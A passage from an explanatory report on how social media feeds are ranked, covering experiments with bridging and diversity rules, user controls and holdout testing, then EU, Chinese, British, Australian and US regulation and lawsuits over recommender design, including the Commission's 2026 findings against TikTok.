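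People applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, and hires were too rare to compare the algorithms reliably, so the welfare figures depend on the model. The machine-learning method mattered as well as the objective, since a different method with the same target as the original hiring algorithm also drew more applications. And if the service sent everyone the same attractive vacancies, more applicants would compete for the same jobs.

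### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking favours items liked by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 35% of each group like post B. With equal numbers in each party, A has the higher average, 40% to 35%. A bridging system could multiply the two shares instead, which gives A 0.07 and B about 0.12, so B ranks first.

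An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Bridging algorithms favor content that appeals to people who usually disagree, but platforms have made little use of them to rank posts. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which uses bridging to select the user-written corrections shown beneath a post.

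The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment that slightly narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two American parties, is the largest test on real feeds. Stray and colleagues compared five rankings with the platforms' own:

- **Promoting bridging posts** moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- **Promoting bridging and demoting toxic posts** also moved insults and moral outrage down.
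- **Approval from both sides** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- **Challenging stereotypes** showed posts in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse.
- **Adding news** inserted reports from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings.

All five changes reduced polarisation in the estimates, but only two had statistically significant effects on their own. Adding news reduced the polarisation index by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042.

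Averaged over all five rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging need not conflict with a business model built on engagement. The result for X supports this, but people spent less time on the other two platforms, and the experiment measured time rather than revenue.

The rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes also lowered people's ratings of their experiences, by 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations respectively. Both brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen the experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

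The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. It changed feeds only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. If a whole platform adopted this kind of ranking, creators would have a reason to write for both sides, which might make the effect larger, but they might also avoid accurate reporting that one side dislikes.

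### Breaking up clusters of similar posts

A platform can also limit how often a feed shows the same subject. X already does this for authors by lowering the score of each additional post from the same author, and the same rule could apply to subjects. Suppose sad videos score 1.0 for a distressed teenager and everything else scores 0.6. Without the rule, all ten videos in a batch are sad. With X's multipliers, the first two sad videos score 1.0 and 0.625 and stay at the top, but the third scores 0.44 and drops below the other videos.

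The teenager's predicted engagement falls 32%, from 10 to 6.8. If 1% of users are in this position and use the app as much as everyone else, engagement across the platform falls by about 0.3%.

Forced variety fails if the software can't recognise the subject, and Meta's screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive material that its researchers found in teenagers' feeds. It can also annoy people with harmless interests, such as learning the guitar. Platforms can reduce that problem by focusing on the users most at risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average.

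### Letting users decide

Most platforms let people tap "not interested", mute a word or choose another feed. Typically, at most a few per cent of users use such controls, other than following accounts. The eSafety Commissioner cites British research in which some people doubted that the controls worked and others worried about missing what their friends were seeing. Making a "hide post" button easier to find led people to hide more posts, but also to block and report less.

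Platforms can improve the feed for everyone by using negative feedback from the few users who give it. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. When it used this feedback to predict what other users would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse such a system by reporting posts they want to bury, so some platforms limit how much these reports count.

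Far more people use a protective setting when it is on by default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. In another internal study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and didn't change general well-being. Making a protection the default can therefore increase its use without making it more effective.

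A feed without profiling doesn't use a person's past behaviour, so it can't detect that they linger over diet videos. It may show the newest posts or whatever is popular with everyone. Platforms lose engagement with such feeds. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Users also lose much of what they like about recommendations. Moehring and colleagues warn that if the only alternative is a poor feed, people will switch back, and platforms can then claim that users prefer engagement ranking.

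#### Ranking by an outside party

"Middleware" lets someone other than the platform rank the feed. Users could then choose a ranking from someone who earns nothing from their time. The browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used on X, for example, sent posts to an outside server for scoring before they appeared. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a similar tool that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

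But an extension can mostly just rearrange what the platform has already selected. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that was the top 30 to 50 items at a time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) notes that outsiders have less and less access to the wider pool of posts. The server's operator also sees what each person reads, so users have to trust another company with their data. Even among people recruited for the challenge, only 9,386 of the 17,095 who installed the extension both kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

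### Breaks and friction

Time limits, reminders and switching off autoplay make it easier to stop using an app. These changes conflict most directly with advertising revenue because users benefit by spending less time on the app. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, limits that users set for themselves reduced app use by 16%. If a platform shows the same number of advertisements per hour at the same price, it loses about 16% of its advertising revenue from users who respond this way. A subscription service loses no revenue immediately, provided these users renew.

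Weak versions of these design changes cost the platform less but can fail, as the Chinese bedtime campaign did. A platform should therefore measure whether people stop using it sooner, not how many have switched the tools on.

### What "Better Feeds" proposes

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to serve "long-term value", meaning what people want when they think ahead, but don't prescribe one formula for it. They want platforms to back any claim that they do so with users' stated wishes or survey answers. They also want every user to have a choice of feeds, including at least one built for long-term value. Minors should get such a feed by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know what benefits them.

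Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish ranking weights that outsiders can compare, unlike X's raw weights. They would multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the prediction it applies to. If the standard deviations were 0.0001 for reports and 0.05 for likes (invented figures), X's weights of −234 and 0.708 would become about −0.023 and 0.035, so likes would affect the order of the feed more than reports.

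Moehring and colleagues' most unusual demand is that companies publish the measures they use to judge the teams that build recommenders. Technology companies often give a team a few numerical targets and may tie pay to them. A platform can announce that it cares about well-being while rewarding its engineers only for the time users spend on it. Meta's *2026* (2026), for example, presents a 7% rise in views of posts and videos on Facebook as an achievement of its ranking improvements. Because a company could publish one set of targets and use another, Moehring and colleagues also suggest independent audits.

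#### How a year-long holdout reveals a harm

Under one proposal, each platform would start a new holdout group every year and keep that group's version of the service unchanged for at least twelve months. The platform would publish how many people in each group were still active and what they said about their experience.

Suppose a platform makes its notifications pushier. People who stay spend 2% more time in the app, but 1.4% of users leave each month instead of 1%.

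| Time since the change | Still active, holdout group | Still active, new version | Total use compared with the holdout group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 99.5% | 99.3% | +1.8% |
| 3 months | 97.0% | 95.9% | +0.8% |
| 6 months | 94.1% | 91.9% | −0.4% |
| 12 months | 88.6% | 84.4% | −2.8% |

A two-week test would make the change look like a success. After a year, the platform has lost both users and viewing time.

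If the notifications made people lose sleep but didn't drive them away, these columns would show only a gain. The platform would need surveys to detect the harm, and those surveys would need many respondents. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect a change of 0.02 reliably, a platform would need about 39,000 answers from each group, which is feasible for Facebook but not for a small rival. Narrow questions, such as those about lost sleep or unwanted messages, are more likely to show a difference.

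The proposed holdout also can't detect harm from a feature that both groups already have, such as autoplay, because it compares this year's service with last year's. To measure that harm, a platform has to remove the feature for a random group of users, as Meta has done with advertisements and Twitter with personalised ranking.

A company could also make its new version look good by neglecting the old one, for example by no longer retraining the holdout group's models, which would gradually make that group's feed worse. Auditors would therefore need to inspect both versions. Moehring and colleagues would allow platforms to give the holdout group any change meant purely to prevent serious, immediate harm. TikTok did the opposite when it withheld its fix for clusters of harmful videos. But if the holdout group gets a fix too, auditors can't use that group to test whether the fix works.

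### When better design pays for itself

Undoing a harmful change can reduce a platform's use for months. In the notification example, a platform that went back to gentler notifications would lose almost 2% of its total use at first. It would break even after about five months, when the users it had kept made up for the drop, and would need about ten months to recover all the use it had lost. A team with a six-month target would therefore have reason to leave the notifications alone.

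The number of months to break even is roughly the initial percentage loss of use divided by the percentage-point drop in monthly departures. Here that is 2 divided by 0.4, or about five months. If the gentler version reduced monthly departures by only 0.05 points, breaking even would take more than three years.

Better design is therefore most likely to be profitable when it removes something that annoys many users enough to make them leave. YouTube lost viewing time when it demoted tabloid-style videos but recovered it within three months, and Meta has a commercial reason to keep its Reels survey. Platforms are likely to adopt such changes on their own if they wait long enough to see the benefit.

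Platforms have much less reason to adopt a remedy when the harm is the extra use itself, when users have nowhere better to go, or when the harm falls on other people. Someone who enjoys insulting political opponents, for example, may stay on the platform for years. Hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9%.

Protecting a small group of vulnerable users rarely benefits the platform commercially either, because the platform would gain few users even if all of them stayed. It also reduces engagement only slightly, by about 0.3% in the example of the distressed teenagers. But product teams work with much smaller changes. That loss is almost 30 times the app-wide gain that TikTok's engineers reported as significant when they tested a new way of finding videos. A team with an engagement target will notice the loss and is unlikely to accept it unless managers change the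 target or a regulator forces the team to.

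## What do the European Union and other governments require of recommenders?

A regulator can order a platform to make its feed safer, or it can make an unsafe feed so expensive that managers choose to change it. The European Union tries to do both through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two further laws, one to protect children and one to protect consumers in general.

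### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA lets platforms choose their own ranking formulas, but five of its articles directly concern recommenders. It defines "very large" services as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the recommender and how users can change them | Online platforms, except small companies |
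| 28 | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security | Platforms open to minors, except small companies |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 35 | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Very large platforms and search engines |

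Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most in its ranking and explain why they matter more than others. It can do this in words and does not have to publish its ranking weights the way X did. A user may therefore learn that viewing time counts, but not whether tapping "not interested" would outweigh it. A platform that offers several feeds must also let users switch between them easily from the feed itself.

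In Article 38, profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The feed without profiling doesn't have to be the default or meet any standard of quality. Moehring and colleagues' warning applies here, because people who try a poor alternative will go back to the engagement-ranked feed.

Articles 34 and 35 reach further because they cover foreseeable harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. The Commission has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the company failed to assess it properly or do enough about it. It doesn't have to prove that a feed made anyone ill, so its standard is much easier to meet than the one researchers face when they try to show that social media causes depression.

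None of these articles mentions addictive design, but Recital 83, part of the DSA's explanatory introduction, refers to "online interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions". The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* argues that this strongly supports reading the risk duties to include such design.

Article 28 is even vaguer. The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that platforms got a clearer idea of what it requires only when the Commission published non-binding guidelines in summer 2025. The guidelines treat scrolling and clicks differently from what users say they want. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, no regulatory framework had made that distinction before. The guidelines also recommend that a user's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed.

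### The Dutch ruling on Meta's feed settings

A Dutch court has considered what counts as offering users a choice of feeds. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam because users had to know where to find the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them.

On 2 October 2025 the court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. It regarded the automatic reset as a dark pattern, which the DSA prohibits on platforms. The court gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission and European regulators should handle such questions, not the courts of individual countries.

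The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it was provisional, and it covered only one country. It still complicates a common criticism of the DSA, made by the DSA Observatory (2026), that neither the risk duties nor the rules on dark patterns give consumers concrete rights they can use against a platform. In Amsterdam, a private organisation used the DSA against a platform and won, but it was enforcing a specific duty about feed settings. A user who wanted a court to order "effective" protection from rabbit holes would have a much less specific duty to rely on.

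### The Commission's three findings against TikTok in 2026

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings. It has told TikTok what it believes and why, but has not decided that the company broke the law.

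The February findings concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found the app's time limits too easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

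The Commission relied partly on research into behavioural addiction, a label that clinicians dispute for most users. Its complaint about time limits doesn't depend on that label, because a tool that people dismiss with one tap can fail whether or not they are addicted. Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law* reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

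The findings of 24 July dealt with a different danger, that a recommender can show children's videos to strangers. Minors can make their TikTok accounts public, and the For You feed can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC.

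#### The November case against the feed itself

On 6 November the European Commission challenged how TikTok picks videos, arguing in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. If the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, the repetition can damage mental health, especially in minors and vulnerable adults.

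Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators, advised by specialists in mental health and system design, examined about 20,000 videos as well as records from inside TikTok. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips. One official called this the "least harmful" category.

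That choice strengthens the case against the recommender. If the investigators had studied videos that encourage suicide, TikTok could have replied that it needed better moderation. When the rules allow every video, deleting more of them would not solve the problem, and the remaining question is how often the feed repeats the subject. The choice is also consistent with TikTok's finding that most of the videos about sadness or personal struggles in Chase Nasca's account broke no rule.

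Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests, but outsiders therefore can't judge how typical the 20,000 videos were. Amnesty International had found a similar pattern using artificial accounts.

According to Martin, the Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective because its attempts to disperse similar videos don't work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

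For example, suppose a sad video scores 0.9 for expected viewing time and a football video scores 0.5. Tapping "not interested" subtracts 0.5 from the score of sad videos, so the football video moves ahead, 0.5 to 0.4. If the system halves the penalty every day, sad videos score 0.65 the next day and return to the top, because expected viewing time again outweighs the user's feedback.

The European Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time as a signal. It also wants easier-to-find user controls and regular tests of the algorithm, as Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

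If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, it would protect people who linger over a video they would rather not see again. But a teenager who likes and shares sad videos would still be shown more of them. The feed would also get worse for the many people who seldom tap anything, because TikTok would have little evidence of what they enjoy. A platform that depends on explicit preferences would have to ask for them more often or more skilfully.

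TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture. It says users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

#### What TikTok's own risk report measured

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok grouped the danger from repeated viewing of permitted videos with extended use and social comparison in a broad category called "online engagement risks", and gave the whole category one rating (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

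To support the lower rating, TikTok pointed to its removal of videos about suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its dispersal system works on videos that it leaves up, so, as Isola observes, removal figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also omits how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures tools for users by how many people adopt them rather than what they achieve.

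A better test would take the hundred recommendations that follow an account's first sad video and count how many cover the same subject, with and without dispersal. TikTok could have run this comparison on real users from the holdout group it kept in the United States.

#### How much a fine would hurt

TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply. The Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, before it decides. The Commission can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, as it did in December 2025 for the part of the TikTok proceedings on advertising transparency.

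Suppose a harmful feature raises a platform's European revenue by 8%, and Europe accounts for a quarter of its worldwide revenue. The feature then adds 2% to worldwide revenue each year, so the maximum fine, 6% of worldwide revenue, would cancel three years of gains. The TikTok proceedings have already lasted more than two and a half years, and a delay that long could let a company earn back most of the fine before paying it.

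The Commission can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with a decision. In the example, the maximum penalty is two and a half times what the feature earns. The daily penalties could therefore do more than the fine to make a company change its feed, but only once the Commission has issued a decision.

### The cases against Meta

The Commission opened a similar investigation into Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, suspecting that their design might stimulate addictive behaviour in children and lead them into rabbit holes. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risks to under-13s who get onto the two platforms, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026). That finding concerns children's access to the platforms rather than how Meta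 ranks what they see. The separate preliminary finding of December 2026 concerns scam advertisements.

In November, officials acknowledged that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes and said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok", but they declined to discuss other companies.

### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the Act's rule on recommendations to children. The Act isn't yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to it.

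The fullest account of the rule, Article 10, is in Rijo (2026), *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. When recommending to anyone under 18, platforms would have to:

- give the most weight to preferences the user has stated
- switch off by default any recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals, such as how long the user watched something
- use no personal data from outside the service
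- avoid suggesting content that poses a risk, including a risk that comes from seeing it repeatedly

They would also have to evaluate their recommenders by measures of quality, safety and mental health.

Martin describes the rule as a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals. Article 10, as Rijo reports it, is stricter in one respect because by default these signals could not drive recommendations even in combination with others. But "by default" suggests that someone could turn them back on. If a 15-year-old can do so with one tap, the platform has a strong incentive to keep suggesting it. Members of the European Parliament had asked for an outright ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

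Likes are hard to classify. A child taps the button deliberately, so a like is more explicit than a pause over a video, but platforms already optimise for this kind of engagement. If platforms could count likes as stated preferences, they could keep much of their current ranking.

Article 9, on addictive design, would bar social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage minors to use the platforms compulsively or excessively. Galissaire lists examples from the text, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that users lose if they don't return regularly.

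"Excessive" will need interpretation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's distinction between addictive and engaging features could help, because a regulator could test whether young people turn a feature off if they can choose in advance.

#### Age limits and the features that trigger them

The proposal would also stop under-15s from opening their own accounts on services that pose a risk to them. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most an hour of use a day.

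A service counts as risky if it has any of several features, including livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, and designs that encourage uninterrupted use. Dreyer points out that every popular platform has at least one. But a network that showed children only their friends' posts and had none of these features could in principle avoid the age limit, so the rule would give companies a commercial reason to build simpler services for children.

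The proposal doesn't cover messaging services, although Dreyer notes that many of the risks to children from contact with others arise there. The age limit also applies only to accounts, so a younger child could still watch videos on a site that doesn't require one.

#### The cost to everyone's privacy

Platforms would have six months from the date the rules apply to identify existing account holders under 15. They would have to disable any account whose holder's age they couldn't establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly confident of the holder's age, for example because the account is old enough or has a credit card attached.

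According to Galissaire, the design rules would apply to everyone by default, including adults, until the provider had established that the user was over 18. A 40-year-old who wanted the ordinary feed would have to let the platform estimate their age or check proof of it.

Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, argues on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the proposal would put services behind age gates, spread intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. How serious the privacy problem is depends on the technology, since a check that confirms only that someone is over 15 reveals much less than a copy of a passport. The objection is stronger against the age limit than against the design rules, because a platform could follow the design rules without checking ages by giving everyone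 the safer feed, which many adults might prefer.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It covers deceptive and addictive design, personalised pricing, consumers' rights to switch features off, and fines. Like the KIDS Act, it still needs approval from the Parliament and the Council. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

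One argument for a new law is that the DSA covers only some of the companies that use these designs. Its rules for online platforms apply to services that publish what users upload, so they don't cover autoplay on Netflix, which makes or licenses its programmes, or a shop that sells only its own goods. The DSA's ban on dark patterns also excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. Before the proposal, the DSA Observatory argued that an ambitious Digital Fairness Act would have to fill the gap on addictive design.

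Consumer law already requires online sellers to tell buyers when they have personalised a price through automated decisions. It doesn't require them to reveal what the price would otherwise have been, so the disclosure doesn't show buyers whether they are paying more. For widespread violations across borders, the maximum fine that national authorities can impose must be at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries affected, a smaller base than the worldwide turnover used for DSA fines.

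The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The estimate covers many practices unrelated to recommenders, such as making subscriptions hard to cancel.

#### Will people switch the features off?

Days before publication, Isola expected the law to require companies to give consumers accessible and effective controls for disabling features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Critics object that this leaves users to disable the features themselves. Meta's internal figures on hidden like counts support this objection. If people switched off autoplay as rarely as they hid like counts, a right to switch it off would help fewer than one person in a hundred.

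The comparison may be too pessimistic. People who struggle to stop watching have a stronger reason to look for a switch than people who are mildly bothered by likes, and most participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's study used the time limits after guided setup. How the app presents the choice would therefore matter more than whether it offers one. A question when the app first opens would reach far more people than a switch three menus down.

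Some people, like some viewers in the Netflix experiment, value autoplay's convenience, so there is also a reason not to impose the safer setting on adults. An easy-to-find switch that the app never resets would let them keep autoplay.

### Overlapping laws and freedom of expression

If both proposals pass, several laws could apply to the same feature. When TikTok automatically plays the next video for a 16-year-old, the DSA would require it to assess the risk, the KIDS Act would prohibit designs likely to encourage excessive use, and the Digital Fairness Act might give the user a right to turn autoplay off. Galissaire adds that the AI Act could also apply to some products, and that the KIDS Act calls for the authorities to coordinate.

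The proposal would reduce this problem by using existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Because their powers overlap, these regulators can still reach different decisions on the same question. For example, a consumer authority might accept an off switch while the Commission demands that the feature be off by default. A company with many lawyers can handle conflicting decisions more easily than a small rival.

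The risk to expression comes mainly from measures that target particular topics. To space out videos about sadness, a platform must decide which videos are sad, and its software may also hide a recovering patient's advice or a campaign for better mental health care. Commission officials stressed that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. But creators lose most of their audience when the feed stops recommending their videos, even though anyone can still find the videos by searching.

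Dropping viewing time as a signal avoids much of this problem, because the same rule would apply to content about football and content about depression. Dreyer explains that there is also a constitutional reason for the KIDS Act to regulate design rather than content. Judging content is a cultural matter that belongs to the member states, while the EU can set common rules on design under its power to regulate the internal market.

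### China, the United Kingdom and Australia

China regulated recommendation algorithms earlier and in more detail than the EU. Rules in force since March 2022 prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must let people turn off personalised recommendations and select or delete the labels used to target them. The rules also forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, which goes further than the EU's current requirement to disclose personalised prices.

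The same rules serve political control. Providers must promote "mainstream values", and those whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Fines under the rules themselves are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the authorities can also temporarily stop a service from adding new information.

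The United Kingdom regulates recommenders by category of harmful content. Since July 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator, has required risky services under the Online Safety Act to keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These rules are easier to enforce against a single dangerous video than against a long run of mild ones, the problem the Commission took up with TikTok.

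Australia has concentrated on restricting children's access to social media. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The law doesn't tell platforms how to rank posts for the remaining users. The United Kingdom has announced its own ban for under-16s, as LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*.

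An age limit could ease the collective trap in which children stay on a platform because their peers do. But it would not protect a vulnerable 17-year-old, and the platform may treat children who get around the limit as adults.

### What the rules have changed so far

The DSA had its clearest effect on an engagement feature in 2024. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app that gave users points for watching and liking videos, in France and Spain. After the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok withdrew them and promised not to bring them back to the EU. The Commission made that promise binding in August 2024. The case took 105 days, but it concerned a new programme that TikTok could give up without changing its main feed.

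Changing the main feed is taking longer. Amnesty found rabbit holes on its French test accounts in 2025, about two years after the DSA's risk duties began to apply to TikTok. The test had no comparison with French feeds from before the law, so it shows that the problem remained but not whether the feeds had improved. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking of posts.

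The Australian government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies acted on the law, but not how many children stopped using the platforms, since one child can have several accounts and can open another. It also doesn't show whether those who stopped were better off.

China's limits on gaming suggest that compliance with a rule shouldn't be taken as proof that the rule works. In 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the restriction and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. Their data didn't identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors, and the study covered only part of the games market.

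## Can platforms be held liable for their algorithms in the United States?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so pressure on recommenders comes mostly from lawsuits and state laws. In 2026, juries in two states and then a New Mexico judge held Meta liable in cases about harm to young people. But the judge left Meta's ranking of posts alone, and Meta says it will appeal.

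### The two legal shields

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a newspaper prints a reader's libellous letter, the victim can sue the newspaper. If the reader posts the same text on Facebook, the victim can sue the reader but not Facebook.

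The New Mexico ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), sets out the test that many courts use. Section 230 protects a company if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. The outcome of disputes over algorithms usually depends on whether the claim treats the company as a publisher. The claim fails if the company has the alleged duty only because it publishes content.

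The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, whether through laws or through damages awards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that a platform's choices about which posts to allow and promote can be protected expression, much like a newspaper editor's. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

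Which shield applies depends on how a court describes ranking:

| What the court takes ranking to be | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing other people's posts | Protects the platform | May also protect it |
| The platform's own speech | Does not protect it | Probably protects it |
| The design of a product | Does not protect it | Protects it weakly or not at all |

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' algorithmic recommendations. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), one court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because it considered arranging posts to be part of publishing them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another court allowed a lawsuit over a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. It treated the recommendation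 as TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not protect but the First Amendment might. Plaintiffs therefore have the best chance if they can persuade a court that they are suing over a product rather than publishing or speech.

### The argument that a feed is badly designed

A parent who sues TikTok for showing a child videos about self-harm is likely to meet a Section 230 defence. Section 230 is less likely to protect the company if the complaint is about how it designed the app, such as sending notifications at 2 a.m. and offering no effective time limit. The parent must then show that TikTok failed to take reasonable care, for instance because it knew of the risk and had a safer design available, and that this failure was a substantial cause of the child's injury. Lawyers may argue that the app is a defective product or that the company designed it negligently, and the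 evidence for both is much the same.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was an early success for this approach. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and the app rewarded users for unspecified achievements. Parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The appeals court let the case proceed because the claim concerned the consequences of Snap's design and did not depend on any picture a user had posted.

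A platform's feed is hard to separate from the content it shows. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of the suits against social media companies, considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete to proceed, but ruled that Section 230 barred treating an endless feed or an engagement-driven algorithm as a defect in itself. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies had failed to warn users about known risks.

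### The Los Angeles verdict and the suits behind it

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The judge let it go to trial because the claims were about "product design and other non-speech issues", according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million in total. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence had harmed her, not whether clinicians would call her use an addiction.

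On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. The $6 million matters little to Meta, which takes in that much about every 16 minutes. The trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth.

Thousands of similar lawsuits can continue after a ruling on 10 August, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, denied an appeal by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which had argued that Section 230 made them immune. Plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies' designs caused their injuries, which is difficult when bullying, family trouble or an existing illness could also explain them.

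### The New Mexico case

New Mexico avoided some of that difficulty by suing on behalf of the public. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the two parts of the state's case against Meta to a fine for past misconduct and a bill for cleaning up pollution.

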